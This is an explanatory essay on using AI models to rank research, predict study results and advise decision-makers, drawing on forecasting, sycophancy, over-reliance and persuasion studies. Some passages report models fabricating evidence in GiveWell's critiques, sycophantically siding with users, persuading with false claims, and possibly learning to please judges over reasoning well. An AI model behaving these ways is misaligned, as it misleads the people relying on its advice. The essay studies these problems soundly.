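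Lee, a philosopher at the University of Washington, worries about how people will use scores from machine-learning models that predict whether a repeat of a psychology or economics study will succeed. The models were right for 65–78% of 317 repeated studies. They were trained on data from 96 psychology studies, in which a repeat counted as successful if the team that ran it said so. By that measure, 39% of repeats succeeded in the project that supplied the data. When researchers combined the original and new data instead, 68% of the studies showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

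A low score from these models is therefore poor evidence that a claim is false. Lee uses the term "inference by false ascent" for the mistake of giving a narrow measure a grander name, such as "replicability", and then using it for decisions it doesn't fit. The ministry would make this mistake if it dropped every tutoring study with a low score.

### A competition on disputed questions

Most AI research tools give one user an answer that may be hard to share or build on. FLF wanted entries to its 2026 competition to be reusable by others. Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) announced prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 each in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*. FLF divides the work into ingestion, which turns messy sources into usable records; structure, which records who made each claim and what supports or contradicts it; and assessment, which means deciding what to believe or investigate next.

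The three test cases are difficult in different ways. On the origin of COVID-19, two well-informed people argued for more than 15 hours in a $100,000 debate in 2024. Two expert judges ruled decisively that the virus had spread from animals, but the losing side complained that the format favoured whoever had memorised more. FLF consider the question of whether black holes at the Large Hadron Collider are dangerous essentially settled, so the task is to show what the safety argument depends on and where it is weakest. With eggs, much of the work is deciding what to ask, since the answer may differ from person to person.

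One of the $5,000 awards went to Bruce Lewis for HowTruthful, a website that shows one statement at a time with the arguments for and against it. In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026) explains that he had resisted adding AI because he wanted people to judge what was true. For his entry, he used AI for the tedious work of breaking essays and videos into separate statements and linking each video claim to the moment the speaker makes it. People can correct the AI's output, and only people rate the statements. The judges called the entry promising but disagreed about the interface, and they wanted more work on the underlying software so that many people could use it together.

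A prize shows that judges found a design convincing. To learn whether the design improves people's conclusions, researchers would have to give it to some readers and not others, then compare their answers. The origin of COVID-19 would be a poor subject for that trial, because there is no agreed answer to score readers' answers against. The black-hole question would be easier to score, and researchers could also plant a flaw in the safety argument and ask readers to find it.

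## Ranking research questions and projects

After reviewing the evidence on tutoring, an education ministry may have a dozen unanswered questions and enough money to study only one. A model can help with the factual parts of the choice, such as estimating whether a proposed study is likely to work. The rest depends on what the ministry values, which people have to decide.

### From a list to a ranking

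The ministry first lists its options and states its criteria. Some funders use importance (how much an answer would be worth), tractability (how likely the work is to produce one) and neglectedness (how little anyone else is doing about it). For a single study, the three combine into one estimate:

expected value = value of the answer × chance that the study finds it × chance that nobody else would

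The table compares three possible studies, using invented figures.

| Question | Value of the answer | Chance that the study finds it | Chance that nobody else would | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does tutoring help pupils who are still learning the national language? | £8 million | 50% | 60% | £2.4 million |
| Do free school breakfasts improve attendance? | £12 million | 60% | 30% | £2.16 million |
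| Why do new mathematics teachers leave? | £5 million | 40% | 90% | £1.8 million |

The tutoring study ranks first, but the breakfast study would overtake it if the chance that nobody else would answer the breakfast question were 34% instead of 30%. A model can write a short program that recalculates the ranking under thousands of assumptions and finds thresholds like this one. Here, the ministry would do well to ask other funders about their plans before refining any other figure.

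A model can also help with the middle two columns. It can look up how often similar trials recruited enough schools, and search registers of planned studies for work that would make the ministry's own study unnecessary. The first column is harder to hand over, because the £8 million includes a judgement about how much progress by children new to the language matters compared with better attendance for everyone. A model will supply a figure if asked, but by using it the ministry would adopt a policy that no minister had chosen. Ministers would do better to set the weights themselves and have the model show how the ranking changes with them.

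The list may leave out the best option. Once the options are ranked, the ministry can ask the model for ideas that would score higher than the top one on the same criteria. For example, another funder may already be running a tutoring trial, and adding a language test to it could answer most of the question at a tenth of the price.

### Predicting the results of research

Estimating whether a study will succeed is the part of the ranking that researchers have tested most. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from recent papers and wrote a second version of each with a different result. When asked to pick the real one, 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. Guessing would score 50%. Models with 7 billion parameters, small even then, did about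 as well as larger ones. A version with extra training in neuroscience reached 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

The real abstracts might have been in the models' training text. The researchers tested for memorisation by looking for passages that a model predicted much better than their complexity would suggest. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts did not. This test is weak because articles known to be in some models' training text looked much like articles known to be absent. Better evidence against memorisation is that a model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test abstracts, also beat the human experts.

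It is less clear what the models had learned. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on the test, so a high score doesn't require anything like a scientist's reasoning. The test is also easier than a funder's task, because a funder has to predict before anybody has done the work and has no finished abstract containing the correct result.

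In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in survey experiments. They gave it an imaginary American's profile and the experiment's material, recorded its answer and repeated this for many profiles. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions. Their final paper, published in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 70 experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. They remained accurate for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so leaked answers probably don't explain the accuracy. Well-known open-weight models also did well.

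GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, which adds that human forecasters made the same mistake. Its predictions were less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to pooled expert forecasts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts for one complex experiment about emotions and gender had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, was only 0.07.

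The ministry's language question is about whether tutoring works differently for one group. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and models seem to be worse at predicting interactions than main effects. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. It also reports that, in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), models were about 78% accurate on 276 experiments carried out in real settings.

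If the ministry is already almost sure that free breakfasts improve attendance, and the model gives that result a very high probability, a trial will probably teach the ministry little. A funder should therefore not simply choose the studies with the most predictable results. A prediction near 50% may be a better reason to pay for a trial. The prediction cannot replace the trial, however. The sociologist Josef Brüderl fears a degenerative process in which simulated results enter the data that researchers use to produce further simulations.

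### Choosing between research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to the one funders face. They gave a model summaries of two methods for the same AI research task, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from earlier papers and gave it a tool that searched for related research. The trained model chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Models without this training did no better than guessing, even with the search tool.

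At least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The researchers also showed the model each pair in both orders and counted its answer as wrong if it chose a different idea when the order was reversed. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the worse idea made little difference to the system's accuracy.

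The comparison with people was much smaller, covering 45 pairs on language technology. Five specialists voted on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. The most accurate specialist on each topic, whom the researchers could identify only afterwards, would have brought the human score to 27. Luck could plausibly explain the system's lead. The system also chose correctly on 21 of 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, where answers could not have leaked, but coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

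Smaller, cheaper models may be able to learn to pick the better research idea. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models with this kind of training matched or beat frontier models at the task. It covered only language technology and did not establish how much such a model would help a team draw up a shortlist. However, Wen and colleagues found that the same training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 53.7%.

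Two later tests limit how far these results extend. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many required a number or a written prediction, so scores were much lower than on two-way choices. The 15 models got 14–26% right and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose with how predictable they considered a question, from about 5% on those they thought impossible to answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported.

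Luo and colleagues found that models were more often right when they were more confident, but the researchers calculated confidence from the probability the model assigned to each abstract. Sehwag and colleagues instead asked the models to state their confidence. A funder using confidence to decide which rankings to check would have to test whether its chosen measure predicts accuracy.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether five current models could predict the effects of 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Three of the models had proposed the changes, half of which were intended to make the program worse. The researchers ran all the changes and had 269 results after dropping failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm in 82% of cases, and the open-weight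 Kimi K3 did so in 69%. The researchers found no sign that the three models favoured their own ideas. They estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would deliver on average about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one, compared with 42% for GLM-5.3 and 36% for Kimi K3.

All five models underestimated large changes, whereas GPT-4 had overestimated effects in the social science experiments. A correction that works in one field could therefore make predictions worse in another. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in results on one task and 2% on another, so a funder can't assume a model that did well on one subject will do well on the next.

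### Ideas that look better than they are

Models can both propose and rank research. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that specialists who didn't know where the proposals came from rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Their system produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to choose the best.

Si and colleagues then tested the ideas by having researchers carry them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea written by either a person or a model. Wen and colleagues, who took their 33 unpublished pairs from this project, report that the work took an average of 103 hours per idea. Reviewers then scored the finished research. The table shows how the scores changed, using figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

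| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though this difference is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

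Selection may explain part of the fall. Anyone who picks the most impressive of 4,000 ideas will tend to pick some that look better than they are, and the human experts did not have thousands of ideas to choose from. Reviewers also have to guess whether an idea will work when they have only a proposal and no results. In either case, a funder that judges model-written proposals on paper alone should expect the research to turn out worse than the proposals suggest. Small pilot studies would be a better basis for the decision.

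### The risk of everyone choosing the same topics

AI can help individual scientists' careers while narrowing what scientists collectively study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) compared natural scientists who used AI with those who did not. AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But as scientists adopted AI, the range of topics they collectively studied narrowed.

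The comparison can't show whether AI caused these differences, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to use it. It also includes machine learning from before language models, so it is a poor guide to how much a chatbot would help a researcher today. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) raises the plausible explanation that AI makes it easier to search close to existing knowledge and may discourage more distant searches. Hao and colleagues think AI would need to help scientists make new observations as well as analyse existing data.

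Ranking tools could further narrow the range of questions that get funded. Suppose 20 funders each choose 5 questions from the same list of 100. They would cover about 64 different questions between them if they chose independently and at random, but only 5 if they all took the top 5 from one model's ranking. Real funders don't choose at random, but their disagreements spread money across more subjects.

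Using a different company's model may not help much. In the neuroscience test, the same questions tended to be hard for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models but only 0.15 between models and people. Adding human judges would therefore bring in more variety than adding a second model. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviews of papers put too much weight on technical soundness and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A funder could also set aside a fifth of its budget for sound projects that the model ranks low.

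### GiveWell's test on its own research

*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones, used AI models to criticise its own work. "Red teaming" here means looking for ways a conclusion could be wrong.

For each of six areas, an AI research tool summarised the academic literature in 15–20 pages. GiveWell then gave a model this summary and its own reports, and instructed the model to think of 20–30 criticisms, check whether the reports already covered each one, estimate how much it would matter and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers decided which of these criticisms deserved further work.

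| Area | Criticisms | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated water | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | At least 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the AI-generated criticisms were useful. By December 2025, its informal impression was that newer models had raised this to about 30%, but it had not repeated the test systematically. Only six of the 17 useful criticisms were new to GiveWell. The other 11 concerned problems its staff had already identified but not mentioned in the documents they supplied. These 11 were still encouraging, because a model that can find known problems in a familiar area might find unknown ones in an area nobody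 has examined closely.

One of the six new criticisms concerned programmes that treat malnourished children. These programmes weigh children at admission, often when they are at their lightest, and again when they leave. Some would have gained weight without treatment, so comparing the two weights overstates the programme's effect. GiveWell agreed that this had probably inflated its estimate, though its model also omitted some benefits of treatment.

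Other criticisms included invented evidence. One, that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems, cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. GiveWell still thought the concern plausible enough to investigate. The models' estimates of how much a problem would change cost-effectiveness often had no sound basis, and GiveWell gave them little weight.

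Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, including an hour reading the criticisms. Six reports would take seven and a half hours and produce six new concerns, which would still need investigating. GiveWell considers this worthwhile in some cases, especially for subjects it has studied less, but doesn't expect it to change its grants much. It hasn't rigorously compared the reports with what its researchers would find if they spent the same 75 minutes reading the literature themselves, the comparison another funder would most want.

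An outside critic argues in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* that the limitations come from asking one model to do everything in a single pass, and built a six-stage system instead. GiveWell's researchers could test this claim by rating criticisms from both methods without knowing their source. GiveWell has had more success with a narrower task. Its blog describes using an AI model, with human oversight, to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations that staff used to find through tedious checking.

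The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, has proposed a more general comparison of AI and human reviewers. The project described in its *Grant Proposal* would measure how many of the problems that models identify are real, whether authors' names or institutions affect the ratings, and where models and human reviewers systematically disagree.

### A test on past decisions

A funder can compare a model with its own panel by giving both old proposals whose outcomes it knows. Suppose 8 of 40 such proposals succeeded, and the funder asks the panel and the model to choose 10 each. Random selection would find 2 successes on average. The panel finds 4 and the model finds 5.

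Random choice would produce 4 or more successes about 9% of the time, and 5 or more about 1.5% of the time. The model's result is therefore fairly good evidence that it does better than chance, but no evidence that it is better than the panel. Suppose 3 successes appear on both lists, the model found 2 that the panel missed, and the panel found 1 that the model missed. If the two were equally skilled, each of the 3 unshared successes would be equally likely to appear on either list, so the model would find more successes than the panel half the time.

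A convincing comparison needs far more cases. If the true success rates were 50% for the model's choices and 40% for the panel's, the funder would need about 400 choices from each, out of some 1,600 proposals, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Overlap between the lists would reduce that number somewhat. Few funders have so many old proposals, so several would have to pool theirs.

The model may have access to the results of the projects it ranks, as it may when it forecasts past events, so the funder should use projects that finished after the model's training data ended and switch off internet searches. People who haven't seen either list should decide what counts as success. The funder should choose the model and its instructions before looking at any scores, because the best of 20 prompts tested on 40 proposals will probably look better than it is.

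Even a large test covers only funded projects. To learn about the kind of project that a panel rejects, a funder could award some grants by lottery among proposals on which the panel and the model disagree, then compare the results.

### When no outcome can settle the question

Some questions never produce an outcome that could show which answer was right. Nobody will be able to prove that the ministry should have studied teachers before breakfasts, or that a foundation was right to put one danger ahead of another. The most serious objection to AI advice on such questions is that developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human judges prefer. A model can earn this reward by reasoning better, or by learning what judges find convincing, such as a confident tone, impressive mathematics or agreement with their own views. If the judges can't tell the difference, more training may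 make the model more persuasive faster than it improves its reasoning.

If this objection is right, we would expect the AI ideas' scores to fall as they did, although selection could also have caused the fall. An adviser on priorities with this fault might keep its good reputation indefinitely, whereas a forecaster with the same fault would score worse once outcomes were known.

One response is to train models on questions that do have outcomes and hope that the skill transfers to the others. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on experimental results, and it became much better at choosing between AI methods. But it is doubtful that the skill would transfer. Bansal and colleagues found large differences between tasks even within machine learning, and comparing schools policy with health research is a much bigger change of task.

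Another reply is to ask models for faults instead of verdicts, because people can often confirm a fault once it is pointed out. GiveWell's staff could see that the weights of malnourished children would tend to recover, and could discover that a focus group did not exist. This works only if the reader knows the subject, and it does not protect against faults the model does not mention.

Developers and funders can also test whether irrelevant factors affect a model's rankings by swapping the order of two proposals, changing the authors' names or rewriting a plain proposal in grander language. A model that passes these tests may still have biases that nobody tested for.

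Defenders of AI advice add that human panels have the same problem. Panels rarely learn what the rejected projects would have achieved, and Wen and colleagues found that specialists often preferred mathematically complex ideas that didn't work. So it is fair not to hold models to a standard that people fail. But developers can train a model against millions of human judgements, so it gets far more practice at pleasing judges than any panel member, and the same model may advise hundreds of funders.

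The ministry can make more of its decisions checkable. When it funds the tutoring study, it can record the model's and the panel's forecasts of whether enough schools will join, whether the study will answer the question and whether another team will publish first. Within a few years it could score these forecasts for every project it had funded and learn whose are more accurate. It could not score the £8 million value placed on the answer this way, so ministers would still have to defend that figure themselves.

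## Advising individuals without weakening their judgement

If the education ministry pays for tutoring, each head teacher will still have to choose a firm and decide how long a contract to sign. Head teachers often make such decisions alone, with little time and no research staff. An AI adviser could help, but they might follow it when it is wrong, or it might only agree with what they already think. After years of relying on it, they might also become worse at making decisions without it.

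### Briefings, questions, objections and warnings

Forethought call their designs for personal decision aids "angels-on-the-shoulder" because the tools are meant to help users become more like the people they would, on reflection, want to be. Some of the designs would do nothing until the user asked.

A briefing tool would prompt the head teacher to say what matters most, read relevant emails and look up what happened at similar schools. It would then suggest options, look for the weak points in each and produce a short summary that gives a confidence level for each point. The head could expand any part of the summary. Forethought thinks models will perform worst on facts that people find hard to put into words, and on unusual situations where standard advice doesn't fit.

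Sometimes people haven't worked out what they want. A tool for reflection would let the user do most of the talking, and would occasionally ask a question. It might ask a head teacher, for example, whether they want tutoring for the pupils' sake or because the school next door has it. Forethought worry that the people with the most to gain, including some leaders of governments and AI companies, may be too fixed in their beliefs to try such a tool.

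A model can also give users arguments against their plans. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, prefers this to the usual arrangement, in which software recommends an answer and then defends it. He wants tools to be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they supply evidence for and against the user's idea and leave the conclusion to the user. He offers this as a design principle and reports no trial of it.

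The last kind of help comes without a request. Forethought's "guardian angel" would watch a person's email and documents for likely mistakes. If the head were about to sign a three-year contract late at night, it might point out that the contract has no break clause and offer to delay the reply or ask a colleague to look. Frequent false alarms would make people switch it off. It would also have to read a lot of private material, which Forethought proposes keeping on the user's device where possible. Forethought acknowledges that similar software could manipulate people's choices.

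### Do people decide better with AI?

Forethought's designs are proposals, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with simpler assistants. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. Most of these AI systems were of older kinds. The same researchers then built AI agents that find new experiments on generative AI and update the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

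Both reviews use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If g is 0.5, the average member of the higher-scoring group does better than about 69% of the other group.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

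AI therefore helped people, but on average the better of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone than they did together. The first row matters most to a head teacher who must make the decision herself. The second row matters when she has to choose between the model's estimate and her own.

In the 2024 review, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did slightly better on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (+0.19). The review had only 34 results for creative tasks, so the true effect there could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is too large to put down to chance.

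Who was better at the task alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (+0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). Two of the three tasks that one team tested with the same experimental design show the contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI's accuracy was 73%, people's was 55%, and people with the AI's help reached 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

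Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any single tool. Only 171 results in the 2026 review allow a comparison with the AI alone. Small experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, which may mean that those with disappointing results were not published. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models that newer ones have surpassed.

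Doctors have had mixed results with language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that newer models were about as accurate as doctors at diagnosing rare blood diseases. The models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

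### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it would have been better to check it or use one's own judgement. It does harm only when the advice is wrong, so experimenters have to include some wrong advice to measure it.

Dratsch and colleagues tested how correct and incorrect advice affected 27 radiologists, in an experiment summarised by *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists were making professional decisions, but about old images rather than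 current patients. The experiment compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how they would have done with no advice, and a real product might be wrong less often.

People may also stop noticing when they don't know something. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question. When they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, they almost stopped declining. They answered more questions but got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy made them ask for advice less often and improved their answers, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI.

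The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggest that users should not simply trust AI less. In that experiment, the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected 28% of the right advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. Even if they had answered correctly every time they rejected wrong advice, they would have been right in only 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

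In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They found more of it among people who trusted AI more and those who enjoyed effortful thinking less. In their third experiment, with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus for a right answer and were told immediately whether they had been right. The share of faulty advice that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but even those given the bonus and feedback still followed most of it.

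### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a fault in the advice itself. A model that would give one head teacher a fair assessment of a tutoring firm may give a more favourable one to a head who has said she likes the firm. Even if she weighs the model's arguments carefully, she could reach the wrong conclusion because it has left out some of the arguments against the firm.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

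In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Neither a less friendly tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI weakened the effects. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, and nobody checked who apologised. Every participant received a reply, so the experiments can't show whether a sycophantic model is worse than no adviser.

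Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without AI advice. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with a model told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

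The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the chats moved people away from their first leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy on tasks with a right answer rose by 0.12. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions beforehand, and 82% expected the gap to widen. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the narrowing to the fact that even a flattering adviser mentions facts and objections the user hadn't thought of. The gap shrank less with the more sycophantic model, so sycophancy did reduce the benefit, but even then choices were no further apart than among people who had not chatted.

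The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Someone dividing money with a stranger has little pride at stake. People describing a quarrel want to hear that the other person was at fault, and the model has only their side of the story. A head teacher asking about a contract is probably more like the person dividing money, and one asking whether she handled a complaint fairly is more like someone describing a quarrel.

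Competition between companies may not solve the problem of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like the present amount of flattery but don't want more. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

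### Loss of skill

Even accurate, unflattering advice could weaken a person's judgement, because people who don't practise a skill may lose it or never acquire it. The harm appears later, when the AI is unavailable or when the user has to notice that it is wrong.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), high-school students practised mathematics with a chatbot. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test without it than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints and withheld the answers largely avoided this harm.

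The experiment is good evidence that AI can make it harder to learn a skill. It is much weaker evidence about whether a head teacher with 20 years' experience would lose a skill she already has, and that loss might take years to show. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their averages don't establish how working with AI affects skills in the longer run.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that reliable answers give people less reason to understand why the answers are true, and that if a whole profession stops understanding its reasons, nobody will be left who can produce or check new knowledge. The argument assumes that people rely on the model for understanding as well as answers, which isn't true of someone who asks the model to explain its reasons and then tests them.

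### Why the same ability can correct or mislead

Persuasion can be useful. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell and was still lower two months later. This doesn't show that the participants went on to make better decisions, but it counts against the view that facts never move people who hold such beliefs. A model may succeed where a relative fails because it can keep answering objections and draw on much more relevant evidence.

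Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and people persuade others, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The best could win £1,000. These debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Extra coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

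The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell the difference, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up. A chatbot given good evidence and told to correct a myth can therefore use the same method as one told to spread it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI moved people towards conspiracy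 theories as well as away from them.

The effects faded over the following months. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

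Unlike these persuaders, a personal adviser may talk to its user every day and know a great deal about her. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), evidence is mixed on whether tailoring arguments to a person's psychology makes them much more persuasive. Repetition may matter more, but an experiment with a single conversation can't measure its effect.

### A procedure for one decision

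A head teacher can guard against several of these problems by keeping a short written log. The experiments above support parts of the procedure, but none tested all of it.

Suppose a firm offers to tutor 30 pupils after school for £30,000 a year, or £12,000 for a single term. The head will keep the programme only if at least 24 pupils attend regularly in the first term. Compared with the yearly contract, buying a single term saves her £18,000 if she then stops, but costs £6,000 more if she continues for two more terms. The single term is therefore better if the chance of reaching 24 pupils is below 75%.

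She writes down her own judgement before she opens the chatbot. She thinks there is an 80% chance of reaching 24 pupils, so she leans towards the full year. Conlon and Schwardmann found that first leanings were a good guide to what people without AI went on to choose, so her note is a reasonable indication of what she would have done alone. She also leaves her view out of her question to the model, so the answer is less likely to echo it.

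Next she asks for the strongest case against the yearly contract. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to find the rule behind a series of numbers with a model's help. Examples that fitted their guess made them more confident, by 9.5 points on average, but less likely to find the rule. Examples that contradicted the guess lowered confidence by 20.6 points. An ordinary chatbot raised confidence about as much as one told to confirm the guess. Users may therefore have to ask for objections, because a model may not volunteer enough.

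The model estimates a 40% chance of reaching 24 pupils and gives three reasons: the last school bus leaves before the sessions end, the firm's advertised attendance rate comes from lunchtime sessions, and attendance at after-school clubs usually falls by 40% before Christmas.

She then checks the facts that could change her decision against sources other than the model. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are the best reason for this step, since their participants couldn't recognise false claims by reading them. The bus timetable supports the first point and a call to the firm confirms the second. She finds no source for the third, so she crosses it out.

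She now revises her estimate to 60%, which is below 75%, and signs for one term. If she hadn't been able to check the important facts, she could have written "I don't know" and asked the firm for more time. She also needs to decide how much weight to give the model. The meta-analyses suggest that people should trust themselves more on things they are better at. The 2026 review found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments might explain this. Here the model can look for objections, while the head knows which parents could collect their children.

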